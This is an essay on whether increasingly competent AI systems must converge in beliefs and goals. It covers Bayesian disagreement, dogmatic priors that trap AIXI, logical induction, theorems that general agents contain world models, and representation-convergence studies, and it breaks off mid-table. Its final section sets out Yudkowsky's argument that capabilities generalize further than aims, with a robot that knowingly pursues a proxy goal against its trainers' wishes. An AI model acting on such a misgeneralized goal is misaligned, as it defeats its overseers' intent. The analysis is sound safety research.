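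Suppose a reasoner gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that a coin will land heads only finitely many times, and spreads it over all the sequences that make the claim true. It gives the other 0.5 to the hypothesis that the coin is fair. A long enough run of tails raises the claim's probability above 0.9, and a stretch of mixed flips can then lower it below 0.1. If the sequence alternates between such stretches forever, the reasoner will keep changing its mind, even though the claim is false. Yet the reasoner is certain that this will not happen, because it gives the set of all such sequences a probability of zero.

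Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* has drawn at least five published replies. One answer is to require probabilities to add up only over finitely many alternatives, which allows Bayesians to doubt that they will converge to the truth. Brian Weatherson replies that modesty requires imprecise probabilities, such as a range from 0.3 to 0.6 instead of a single number.

These replies let a reasoner admit that it might fail, but neither they nor greater competence can prevent the failure. If further flips could always move a reasoner's probability for the claim above 0.9 or below 0.1, some sequence of flips will keep moving it back and forth.

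### Different explanations of the same data

Bayes' rule gives a simple formula for comparing two hypotheses:

P(H₁ | data) / P(H₂ | data) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(data | H₁) / P(data | H₂)

If both hypotheses give the data the same probability, the last fraction is 1. The ratio of their posteriors then equals the ratio of their priors, no matter how many observations there are.

Suppose an anaesthetic stops patients from moving and from forming memories. They might feel no pain, or they might feel pain and forget it. Both hypotheses predict the same behaviour during surgery and the same reports afterwards. One doctor gives them probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02, and spreads the remaining 0.9 over other hypotheses, such as that the drug wears off too early. A second doctor starts with 0.02 and 0.08. If the data rule out everything else, the first doctor ends with 0.8 and 0.2, and the second with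 0.2 and 0.8. Each doctor's ratio between the two hypotheses is unchanged, but the gap between their probabilities for the first hypothesis has grown from 0.06 to 0.6.

Nielsen and Stewart give an example in which a single coin flip turns agreement into disagreement. Suppose a sealed card reads either "heads" or "tails". Ana gives "heads" a probability of 0.1, and Ben gives it 0.9. Both think the coin is fair and the flip is unrelated to the card. Ana's probability that the coin will match the card is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, and Ben's is also 0.5.

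The coin lands heads, so it matches the card only if the card reads "heads". Ana's probability for a match drops to 0.1 and Ben's rises to 0.9. If the coin had landed tails, Ana would have moved to 0.9 and Ben to 0.1. They had disagreed about the card all along, and the flip could not change that because the coin was equally likely to land heads whatever was written on the card. Reading the card would end the disagreement, but if somebody burns it unread, more flips will not help.

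Greater competence does not remove this kind of disagreement, because hypotheses that predict the same observations are equally useful for forecasting. A doctor with better equipment could record brain activity, which might show whether patients feel pain. But that means collecting more data, and other hypotheses could still fit the larger data set equally well. A Solomonoff predictor would favour the hypothesis with the shorter program, but which program is shorter can depend on the programming language.

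### Doubts about the source

Suppose a laboratory keeps publishing reports on whether a drug works, and readers know that 70% of its reports are correct. Enough reports will settle the question, because about 70% will be positive if the drug works and about 30% if it doesn't.

Readers rarely know exactly how accurate a source is. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) start from any model in which people come to agree because they know how the evidence depends on the truth. They prove that a vanishingly small doubt about that dependence can leave a substantial and permanent disagreement.

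For example, say Ana is nearly certain that the laboratory is about 90% accurate, and Ben is nearly certain that it is about 70% accurate. In the long run, the laboratory states in 90% of its reports that the drug works. Ana concludes that it does. Ben finds both possible explanations surprising. Either the drug works and the laboratory is 90% accurate, which is 20 percentage points above his estimate, or the drug fails and the laboratory is only 10% accurate, which is 60 points below it.

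Suppose Ben takes the probability of an error to be inversely proportional to the square of its size. An error of 0.2 is then 0.6² / 0.2² = 9 times as probable as an error of 0.6. If Ben initially gave the drug a 0.1 chance of working, the reports move his odds from 1:9 to 1:1. He ends at 0.5, while Ana ends near 1.

Making Ben more confident in his 70% estimate would not lead him to agree with Ana, because both errors would become less probable by the same factor and the ratio would still be about 9. How he spreads his doubt across the possible errors matters more. If it followed a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, the smaller error would be more than 10²⁷ times as probable as the larger one, and Ben would agree with Ana. Acemoglu and colleagues also work out general conditions under which a small doubt leads to significant disagreement.

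Ana and Ben both expect 90% of future reports to say that the drug works. They can still disagree about whether it does, because "the drug works and the laboratory is 90% accurate" predicts the same reports as "the drug fails and the laboratory is 10% accurate".

Getting better at predicting the reports therefore cannot make the systems agree, but getting better at other tasks might. A system that must also predict which patients recover will learn whether the drug works, and so how accurate the laboratory is. The disagreement lasts only if the systems have no other evidence about the facts that the source reports.

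Shared evidence can also drive people apart for a while. In a 1979 experiment that Nielsen and Stewart describe, people who disagreed about whether the death penalty deters crime saw the same conflicting studies, and both sides grew more confident. Ideal Bayesians can diverge in this way too, though some psychologists consider it plainly irrational. They diverge whenever the one who already leans towards a claim counts the evidence in its favour and the other counts it against.

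Two election experts could reasonably disagree more after learning the same news. In Nielsen and Stewart's example, one expert gives a party a 5/12 chance of winning and the other gives it 7/12. When they learn who won the primaries, they move to 1/3 and 2/3, because the first thinks the party picked its weaker candidate and the second thinks it picked its stronger one. Their disagreement will end once they learn the election result.

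Evidence can also be uncertain, as when someone glimpses a number plate in fog and becomes 80% sure that it starts with a 7. *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics* (Huttegger, 2015) proves that opinions still merge for one type of uncertain evidence, but finds that people can rationally go on disagreeing for other types.

### Actions that an agent never tries

A weather forecaster sees whether it rains regardless of the forecast, but an agent that chooses between actions sees only the results of the action it takes.

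Suppose an agent chooses between two machines every day. The first always pays 0.5, and the agent knows this. The second always pays 0.7, but the agent expects 0.4. It therefore always uses the first machine and learns nothing about the second. All its forecasts of what it will see are correct, but after 1,000 days it has 500 instead of 700.

A patient agent might still try the second machine to find out what it pays. Say its estimate of 0.4 comes from a 25% chance that the machine pays 0.7 and a 75% chance that it pays 0.3. One trial costs 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 on average and reveals which is true. The agent then has a 25% chance of gaining an extra 0.2 on every later day, which is 0.05 per day on average. The trial is worth it if more than two days remain after it.

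But a rational agent can have reasons never to try the second machine. It may be certain that the machine pays 0.4, and so expect to learn nothing. It may care too little about the future, which in this example means valuing each day less than two-thirds as much as the day before. Or it may see more than a 1 in 11 chance that using the second machine will break both machines forever, in which case it will stay with the first, however many days remain.

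*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that such a fear can control even an agent with unlimited computing power. The agent is AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI starts with a universal prior, which gives positive probability to every environment that a program can describe, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Rewards range from 0 to 1.

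Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior for any policy that a program can carry out, such as always using the first machine. This prior, which they call a dogmatic prior, makes AIXI follow the policy as long as AIXI expects more than some small reward ε from doing so.

The construction mixes an ordinary universal prior with one special environment. While the agent follows the policy, the special environment behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts. After the first deviation, it gives no reward forever, a state Leike and Hutter call hell. The special environment gets a weight of 1/2, and the ordinary prior gets ε/2.

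If ε is 0.1, these weights are 0.5 and 0.05, a ratio of 10 to 1. The two predict the same observations as long as the agent follows the policy, so the ratio doesn't change, just as it didn't with the doctors' hypotheses. AIXI therefore always believes there is a 10/11 chance that deviating leads to hell. If deviating doesn't lead to hell, it brings a reward of at most 1, so its expected reward is at most 1/11, or about 0.09. Following the policy brings more than 0.1, so AIXI never deviates and never finds out that there is no hell.

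*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends this result to any Bayesian mixture over the same environments. It pairs each environment with a version of it that punishes deviation and has far more weight.

AIXI still learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but it can perform very badly. Leike and Hutter give the example of a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy with an average reward of only 1/3, when random guessing would average 1/2.

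Their results also create a problem for the formal version of Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which weights environments by a universal prior. An agent can score near the maximum under one universal prior and near the minimum under another. Even an agent that does nothing can come arbitrarily close to the maximum under some universal prior. Scoring agents on a fixed list of practical tasks avoids this problem, but someone has to choose the tasks.

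### Do exploration and competition remove such agents?

One objection is that agents with such false beliefs would not last, because they would either explore and learn or lose to agents that did. Exploration does correct the false belief about the two machines if trying them is safe. An agent that tries the second machine one day in a hundred will soon discover that it pays 0.7. Leike and Hutter note that a Bayesian agent that looks ever further ahead eventually acts optimally even without extra exploration, if its environment always lets it recover from mistakes.

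But some mistakes are permanent. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent that adds exploration to Bayesian planning. In every computable environment, its average shortfall from the best achievable reward goes to zero, whatever universal prior it starts with. To achieve this, it must take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares the agent with the best it could do from its current position. An agent can therefore satisfy it by falling into a trap where its actions make no difference.

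Competition removes agents that earn too little. An agent that earns 0.7 a day will outperform one stuck at 0.5, which is by definition less competent at this task. But competition does not correct mistaken beliefs that don't reduce earnings. Suppose the second machine really pays 0.2, but one agent is certain it pays 0.4 and another is certain it pays 0.1. Neither tries it, and both earn 0.5 a day, which no rival can beat, so they can disagree about it forever. And if using the second machine destroys the agent, the survivors will be those that never tried it, whether their reasons were good or bad.

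Greater competence therefore removes mistaken beliefs that make an agent miss a better option, provided that some agent can try the option and survive. Competent agents can still disagree about options worse than the ones they already choose.

### Mathematical statements that no proof can settle

The continuum hypothesis says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute it, if they are consistent.

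*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes for longer. Standard probability theory cannot model this process because it requires a reasoner to be certain of every theorem from the start.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits at its prices while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues consider their algorithm impractical because it uses resources inefficiently and may take extremely long to converge.

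Logical inductors come to agree on every statement that the axioms settle. If the price of a theorem stayed at $0.90, a trader could keep buying shares and make $0.10 on each. The price of every provable statement therefore goes to $1, and the price of every refutable one goes to $0. Logical inductors can also learn patterns long before they can prove individual cases. If nobody can predict the distant digits of π efficiently, a logical inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to a particular digit being 7, until it can calculate that digit.

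If the axioms neither prove nor disprove a statement, its price settles strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of the continuum hypothesis fell towards zero, for example, a trader could buy one share for 50 cents, another for 25, another for 12.5 and so on, without spending more than $1. No proof will ever show that the shares are worthless, so the trader could accumulate an unlimited number of shares that may each be worth $1. The definition of a logical inductor rules this out.

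*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out only for proved statements would be a market in provability. Shares in the continuum hypothesis and in its negation would never pay anything, so both prices would fall to zero. Logical induction instead values shares in every scenario consistent with the proofs so far, and the two prices add up to 1.

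If a logical inductor's axioms can neither prove nor disprove a statement, the probability it settles on must be at least C × 2⁻ᵏ away from both 0 and 1, where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that writes out the statement and C is a positive constant. Within those limits, one logical inductor could settle at 0.3 for the continuum hypothesis and another at 0.6.

These probabilities must still be consistent with one another. An inductor that settles at 0.3 for a hypothesis must give its negation 0.7 and anything the hypothesis implies at least 0.3. Greater competence makes a system's probabilities more consistent, but does not determine where they settle. No program can sort all mathematical statements into those that the axioms prove or disprove and those that they don't, so two systems that disagree about an unproved conjecture may not be able to tell whether more thinking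 would bring them to agree.

### Beliefs that competence leaves free

Existing AI models may agree about many of these questions because they learned from similar text. But equally competent systems could disagree permanently about:

- what happens in an endless future, such as the exact value that the share of heads approaches
- which of several explanations is true, if all of them predict the same observations
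- how accurate a source is, if nothing else bears on the facts it reports
- what would follow from actions that competent agents have no reason to try
- mathematical statements that the accepted axioms neither prove nor refute

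## What success at tasks forces a system to know

An agent can stay wrong about a machine it has no reason to try, but not if people keep assigning it tasks that involve that machine and it keeps succeeding at them. An agent that does well at many different tasks must know what many different actions lead to, and recent theorems quantify how much it must know.

A *world model* is information a system can use to predict what follows from each action in each situation. Some AI systems have an explicit world model and simulate plans with it before acting. Others, called model-free systems, learn directly which actions tend to work. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good enough at goals with many steps must have a world model, even if nobody built one into it. Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour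 needs no internal model, because a robot can keep sensing the world instead.

### Agents, goals and failure rates

In this set-up, the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability P. For example, a robot that pushes a sticky door might get through with probability 0.7 and stay outside with probability 0.3. Together, these probabilities describe the environment completely.

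The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. This excludes cases like the machine that might break forever.

A goal is a series of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, such as reaching a door and then getting through it. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues' example is a maintenance robot that can either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

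The failure rate, δ, compares the agent with the best possible strategy. If the best strategy would achieve some goal with probability 0.65, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585. The agent must meet this standard for every goal up to depth n. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about the agent's design or training, or about whether its preferences are consistent.

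### How choices reveal beliefs

The proof uses either-or goals. For example, someone might give the robot this goal: either turn left and then get through the door at most 6 times in 10 pushes, or turn right and then get through more than 6 times. After its first turn, the robot can only keep returning to the door and pushing, so its success depends on whether it picked the likelier option. Changing the number 6 gives a series of such goals:

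| Number in the goal | Chance of getting through at most that often | Chance of getting through more often | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

A perfect agent switches from right to left at 7. An observer who sees only the robot's first moves can therefore estimate that the door lets it through about 7 times in 10.

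A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch at the same point. If it turned left at 6, it would succeed with probability 0.35, but the standard requires 0.585. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the observer's estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8.

Ten pushes give only a rough estimate even with a perfect agent, because it would also switch at 7 for doors with probabilities of 0.67 and 0.73. More pushes give a more precise estimate. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole list of probabilities.

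### How accurate the model must be

Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ recovered from the agent's choices satisfies:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each push adds two sub-goals, one for reaching and pushing the door and one for the result. The first turn adds one more, so 10 pushes make a goal of depth 21, and a goal of depth n allows (n − 1)/2 pushes. The bound is the standard deviation of the share of successes in that many pushes, divided by √(1 − δ).

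With a failure rate of 0.1, the largest possible errors are:

| Depth of goals | Attempts | Error if P = 0.5 | Error if P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.047 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.015 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

If two agents both meet this standard at depth 101, the probability estimates recovered from their choices can therefore differ by at most about 0.15 for an outcome with a probability of 0.5. Good forecasters agree in a similar way, but here the agreement comes from success at tasks.

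Agents with high failure rates also need accurate models if their goals are deep enough. If an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 1,001, its model's estimate of P must be within 0.07 of the true value when P is 0.5. Over 500 attempts, one of the two options is nearly always much more likely than the other, so an agent that picks the wrong one will almost never succeed.

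The model can still miss rare events. At depth 101, the possible error for an outcome with a probability of 0.01 is 0.015, which is larger than the probability. Suppose the door has a 1% chance of falling off its hinges at each push. The chance that it survives 50 pushes is about 0.61, so the better bet is that it won't fall. A robot whose model includes the 1% risk therefore makes the same choices on these goals as a robot whose model rules it out. With a failure rate of 0.1, the second robot could keep betting against a fall until the goals involved 75 pushes (depth 151).

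As an agent becomes more competent, its beliefs about common outcomes have to become accurate before its beliefs about rare ones do. An agent could pass a long series of tests while knowing nothing about an accident that happens once in a thousand attempts.

### Agents that look one step ahead

None of this applies to an agent that is good only at immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

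Suppose a robot must pull one of two levers to make a light come on at the next step. It only needs to know which lever is more likely to work. If it pulls the first, the levers' chances of working might be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.02 and 0.01. They might even be equal, since either lever would then be as good as the other. So an observer who sees only this choice can't rule out any probability for either lever.

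An agent has to weigh probabilities more precisely when a goal has many steps, because it may have to choose between two long sequences of steps. For this reason, success at a short, narrow task is weak evidence of understanding. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm without any information about how fast the room loses heat.

### Testing the method

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience, then tried to reconstruct the environment from each agent's choices. With goals up to depth 100, the average error fell from 0.156 for the agents with the least experience to 0.032 for those with the most.

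For the most experienced agents, increasing the goal depth from 10 to 100 reduced the error from 0.066 to 0.032. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem doesn't allow.

However, these agents had explicit world models from the start. They learned the probabilities and planned with them, while the reconstruction procedure used only their choices. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from behaviour, but it doesn't show that model-free agents develop one, and the evidence for that claim is the proof.

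The proof's weak point is the competence it requires. Richens and colleagues describe the goals they use as simple and intuitive, but Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, find them unnatural. Few people would ask a household robot to choose between getting through a door at most 34 times in 50 and more than 34 times. A robot could be very good at cooking and cleaning but bad at such choices, and the theorem would then not apply to it. However, the procedure needs only about n either-or goals for each probability it recovers, and other sets of simple tasks might work as well.

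### One goal instead of many

Harwood and colleagues ask how much an agent must know if it has only one goal. Their agent earns a reward that depends on its state, and collects as much as possible over time. Its policy is the rule for which action it takes in each state.

With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰ possible policies, or about 95 trillion. Suppose an observer initially considers all possible environments equally likely. Each policy is then best in an equal share of them, because swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possible environments to one part in 95 trillion. That is 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits of information.

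This is far less than a full world model, which would need 1,900 probabilities for the same environment. An agent with a single goal can achieve it perfectly while knowing very little about most of its actions' effects.

The figure is 46 bits for every goal that makes some states more rewarding than others. An agent that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to cure diseases need different facts, but their best policies carry the same amount of information about the environment.

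Many agents fall between these extremes. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues study agents that carry out a range of instructions in ordinary language, such as "pick up a red block". They prove that such an agent must have a *partial* world model, which covers the actions that can achieve what the agent intends. For example, a robot arm that can pick up any uncovered block within reach must be able to predict what happens when it tries, but it doesn't have to predict what would happen if it swept all the blocks onto the floor.

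### Randomness and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances and sees the true state of its environment. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), Cifuentes removes both assumptions.

The guarantee covers an agent that chooses at random only if its failure rate is below 0.5. Otherwise the agent could toss a coin for every either-or goal, picking the likelier option half the time, and its choices would reveal nothing. Below 0.5, it has to favour the likelier option whenever the difference is large enough. The error still shrinks roughly as 1/√n, but the guarantee is weaker than for agents that don't randomize.

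Cifuentes also found simpler goals that reveal the model. For an agent that doesn't randomize, comparing two fixed sequences is enough, such as getting through the door on every one of 3 pushes and failing on every one of 8. With these goals, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than the original bound.

The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Suppose the robot is blind. Once it has turned left or right, it can move at random and will eventually push the door as many times as the goal requires, without knowing when it has done so. But its first turn still has to match the likelier option, so it must know how often the door lets it through.

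Cifuentes points out that this result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states, which the robot can't see. If the goals referred only to what the robot observes, a robot that observes nothing could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the building. The result might also not hold if the robot were penalized for taking a long time, because moving at random would no longer be the best strategy.

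*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) states its tests in terms of observations and reaches a more cautious conclusion. When an agent can't see the true state, competence forces it to predict its observations well, but does not in general reveal the probabilities that govern the state, since different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations. The theorems require the agent to do well only on average over a set of tests, which is easier to check than success at every goal.

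An agent that bets a door will open could put the probability at 0.6 or 0.9, so a simple bet doesn't reveal its exact estimate. Nayebi therefore has the agent choose between betting on the door and betting on a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent prefers the door to a lottery with a 0.75 chance, but not to one with a 0.85 chance, it must put the probability that the door will open between those two values. If the agent is perfect and faces ten evenly spaced lotteries, the typical error in the recovered probabilities is at most 0.05.

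Competence also requires memory. Suppose a robot passes a red or green light, then enters a corridor that always looks the same. The exit is on the left 90% of the time after a red light and on the right 90% of the time after a green light. If the robot stores the two histories identically, it has to guess the same way after both. Averaged over the two, it will be right half the time, while a robot that remembered the light would be right 90% of the time. A robot that does better than 50% must therefore remember something about the light.

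Nayebi concludes that the tasks an agent is tested on determine what it has to represent. If no task depends on the colour of the light, the robot can be competent without remembering it.

### What the world model leaves out

Even a complete list of transition probabilities leaves some questions open. Suppose half of all patients recover on drug A and half recover on drug B. The same patients might recover on either drug, or B might work only for the patients A would fail to help. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so two agents could know them perfectly and still disagree about whether a patient who did not recover on A would have recovered on B. Nayebi proves that competence in this setting does not settle such questions.

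Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the environment. Their theorem also doesn't determine how the agent uses its knowledge, since the agent need not consult a model when it plans.

The most important omission is the agent's goal, which Richens and colleagues take as given when they work out the world model from behaviour. Planning uses a world model and a goal to work out behaviour, while inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out the goal from behaviour and a world model. Each method needs two of the three to find the third.

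Suppose a robot always picks the *less* likely option because it wants to fail. It will immediately turn left when offered the choice between never getting through the door and getting through at least once. An observer who assumes the robot wants to succeed will conclude that it believes the door never opens. An observer who knows it wants to fail can see that it switches at 7 and recover the correct estimate of 0.7. The observers draw different conclusions about the robot's beliefs from the same behaviour because they assume different goals.

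In any test of competence, the examiner sets the goals. A robot that passes a test of going through a door must know how the door behaves, but passing doesn't determine which side of the door the robot would aim for on its own.

### Do capable networks represent things alike?

Two agents can know the same facts but store them differently, just as a map and a list of directions can describe the same town. So even if capable systems must know the same facts, they might not have to store them in similar ways.

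Nayebi proves that two agents must group past events in the same way if they face the same tests, make almost no errors and remember nothing that the tests don't require. One agent's memory is then a relabelled version of the other's. Real neural networks store plenty of unnecessary detail, so this result doesn't settle how similar they are.

Researchers can directly compare how different neural networks represent the same things. A network processes each input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called a representation. If a network gives two photographs similar lists, it treats them as similar. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that more capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their evidence included tests on captioned pictures, in which image networks' representations of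 the pictures became more similar to language networks' representations of the captions as the networks became more capable.

Some of this similarity was an artefact. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić identify two reasons why larger networks get higher similarity scores even if their representations are unrelated. One is that larger networks produce longer lists of numbers, and on several standard measures the similarity expected by chance grows with the length of the lists relative to the number of examples. The other is that researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the larger networks have more chances to match by luck.

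To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and recalculated the best match each time. They counted only the part of the original score above the range in which the shuffled scores nearly always fall.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language networks and 1,024 captioned pictures. One common measure, centred kernel alignment, compares the similarities between all the examples at once. Its correlation with the language networks' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For another global measure, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39.

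The correction had much less effect on a local measure. For each picture, Gröger and colleagues found the ten pictures the image network placed closest to it and the ten captions the language network placed closest to its caption, then counted the matches. About 1% would match by chance. The correlation between the share of matches and capability stayed at about 0.85 after the correction. They conclude that capable networks become alike in which things they place near each other, but not in the overall arrangement or the exact distances. They found the same pattern for video, though only with the larger video networks.

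### Which things are related and how far apart they are

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues object that the measures in this comparison differ in two ways. Besides being local, the local measure depends only on which examples are close, while the global measures also depend on how close they are. The global measures may have done worse because they depend on distances rather than because they are global.

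To check, they needed a global measure that ignores distances. They connected all the examples using links with the shortest possible total length, which takes 1,023 links for 1,024 examples. They counted how many of these links the image network and the language network had in common. All 204 pairs of networks shared more links than chance would explain, and the overlap generally grew with capability. Pairs that scored high on the local measure almost always scored high on this one too, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

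This doesn't fully establish that the global arrangement converges, because the two measures overlap. The shortest road network connects each town to its nearest neighbour, and these connections make up at least half of the network's roads. Some of the agreement on the global measure must therefore come from the local agreement that Gröger and colleagues already found.

In the second, more informative part of the study, You and colleagues kept the same neighbours and roads, but gave each shared connection less credit the more the two networks disagreed about its length. A 10% disagreement reduces the credit to 0.91 on a lenient setting, 0.39 on a moderate one, and less than 0.0001 on a strict one.

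| Setting | Local score that remains | Global score that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| Moderate | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| Strict | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores were bound to fall because each setting was stricter than the last, but the link between agreement and capability did not have to weaken, and it did. More capable networks agree more about which things are related, but the trend is much weaker for how far apart those things are. The local and global scores fell at nearly the same rate, which supports the objection that distances mattered more than scale.

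Competence doesn't require systems to agree about the distances between representations. If we multiply one of the numbers in a network's layer by 1,000 and have the next layer divide it by 1,000 before using it, the network gives exactly the same answers as before. But the distances between its representations are completely different, and even the nearest neighbours can change. The agreement about neighbours among existing networks must therefore come from how people train them, not from competence alone.

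### Shared training data

Capable networks may learn similar distinctions because those distinctions are useful, or because the networks learned from much of the same material. Forecasters with the same evidence tend to make similar predictions, so we would expect some agreement between networks trained on the same websites.

Several networks in these studies are clearly not independent. OpenLLaMA is a reproduction of LLaMA, another language model in the sample. CLIP learned from pictures paired with captions, so its training directly encouraged it to arrange pictures according to how people describe them. Other networks, such as DINOv2, learned from pictures without captions, but people still chose what to photograph and which pictures to publish.

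Gröger and colleagues' correction doesn't remove this problem. Shuffling the captions shows how much similarity would arise if the pictures and captions were unrelated. Two networks' agreement will disappear when the captions are shuffled, whether they agreed because they learned from similar data or because each discovered the same facts about the world. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier researchers had named shared training data as one cause of convergence, along with the networks' size and what they were trained to do.

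Networks could agree more as they become more capable because they learn what is useful, or because larger networks absorb more of their training data, including its quirks. Access to the same data doesn't explain the trend by itself, since weak networks can learn from it too. The six AI applications that chose 27 as their random number agreed with one another, but their agreement didn't make them any better at choosing random numbers.

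If usefulness causes the agreement, networks trained on entirely separate data should still come to agree as they improve, mainly about distinctions that help with their tasks. If shared data causes it, such networks should agree much less, while networks trained on the same data should share useless habits as well as useful knowledge. Both studies compared existing networks, in which size, training data and capability vary together. To separate the causes, researchers would need to train equally capable networks on data that don't overlap.

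## Why success at tasks does not settle goals

Training shapes a system's beliefs and aims in the same way, by strengthening whatever led to good scores. But it may work much better on beliefs than on aims. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the best-known argument for this in points 21 and 22 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone.

### Wrong beliefs, wrong goals and what corrects them

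The argument starts from the claim that questions about what the world is like, and what each action would bring about, have one right answer or a small group of them. A system with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions, and training adjusts the system to reduce the error. A faulty way of forming beliefs leads to many wrong predictions, so training corrects that too. Yudkowsky adds that capable thinking has a fairly simple structure that works on very different problems, so once training has produced it, the system can handle situations unlike any it trained on.

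Goals have no single right answer in this sense. An agent can want any of many things and still want it after thinking it over. Training penalizes a wrong goal only if the goal lowers the score on a case the trainers test. If a wrong goal fits the training signal on all of those cases but not on others, experience will not correct it. Yudkowsky also thinks that good aims have no simple structure for training to find. He concludes that a system's abilities will carry over to new situations further than its good aims will.

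Suppose engineers train two robots to pick ripe apples in an orchard where every ripe apple is red. If one robot wants ripe apples and the other wants red apples, they get the same scores. The engineers then move both to an orchard where ripe apples are green. A robot that believes green apples are always hard will be wrong about the first ripe one it squeezes, and it can correct that belief. But the robot that wants red apples need not have any false beliefs. It can know which apples are ripe, predict that the engineers will be disappointed, and still leave the fruit on the trees. Its goal may never change unless somebody trains it again.

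Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured only the passing on of genes, yet it produced people who can fly to the Moon and who use contraception. This is a single case, and training a neural network differs from natural selection in many ways. For instance, training can adjust a network directly in response to each mistake, while selection only affects which genes survive. Yudkowsky anticipates this objection and replies that evolution is the only process people have seen produce a general intelligence. Human evolution does show that a process can produce broad abilities without producing the aim it selected for, but it can't show how often this will happen in AI training.

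The results on forecasting and world models support what Yudkowsky says about beliefs, within limits. Forecasters who avoid heavy losses must mostly agree, and agents that succeed at enough varied tasks must know what their actions lead to. But events correct only the beliefs that affect some prediction or task. Abilities also don't always generalize. Richens and colleagues point out that training an agent to succeed at a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. If an accurate model can't be learned, the agent is not guaranteed to do well on long tasks.

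Yudkowsky's claims about goals depend on three further assumptions about training. The tested cases must be consistent with more than one goal. Training must not strongly favor the intended goal over others that fit those cases. And the system must have something like a goal that persists in new situations, rather than a collection of habits that stop working there. No theorem about prediction or competence establishes these assumptions, and they may hold for some training methods but not others.

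AI safety researchers disagree about these arguments. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) records the views of eight team members, and points 21 and 22 were among the most divisive. One member mostly agreed that abilities generalize further than aims by default, but was hopeful because people manage to apply good aims to new situations. Another thought there might be systems whose aims move towards the intended ones once they are close. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on safety and alignment, told Robert Wiblin in a 2026 interview that no argument compellingly shows that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. He thinks the arguments do make this plausible enough to justify a lot of work on preventing it.

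### Trading beliefs against values

Choices depend on both beliefs and goals, and a difference in one can cancel out a difference in the other, which complicates any sharp contrast between the two.

Suppose two farmers, Mira and Tom, must each decide what to plant. Wheat grows only in a dry year and rice only in a wet one, while barley grows in either. Mira thinks the two kinds of year are equally likely. Tom thinks the chance of a dry year is only 0.25, but he cares more about having a crop in a dry year, when his neighbours go hungry. The table shows how much each crop is worth to them:

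| Crop | Mira: dry (0.5) | Mira: wet (0.5) | Mira's expected value | Tom: dry (0.25) | Tom: wet (0.75) | Tom's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
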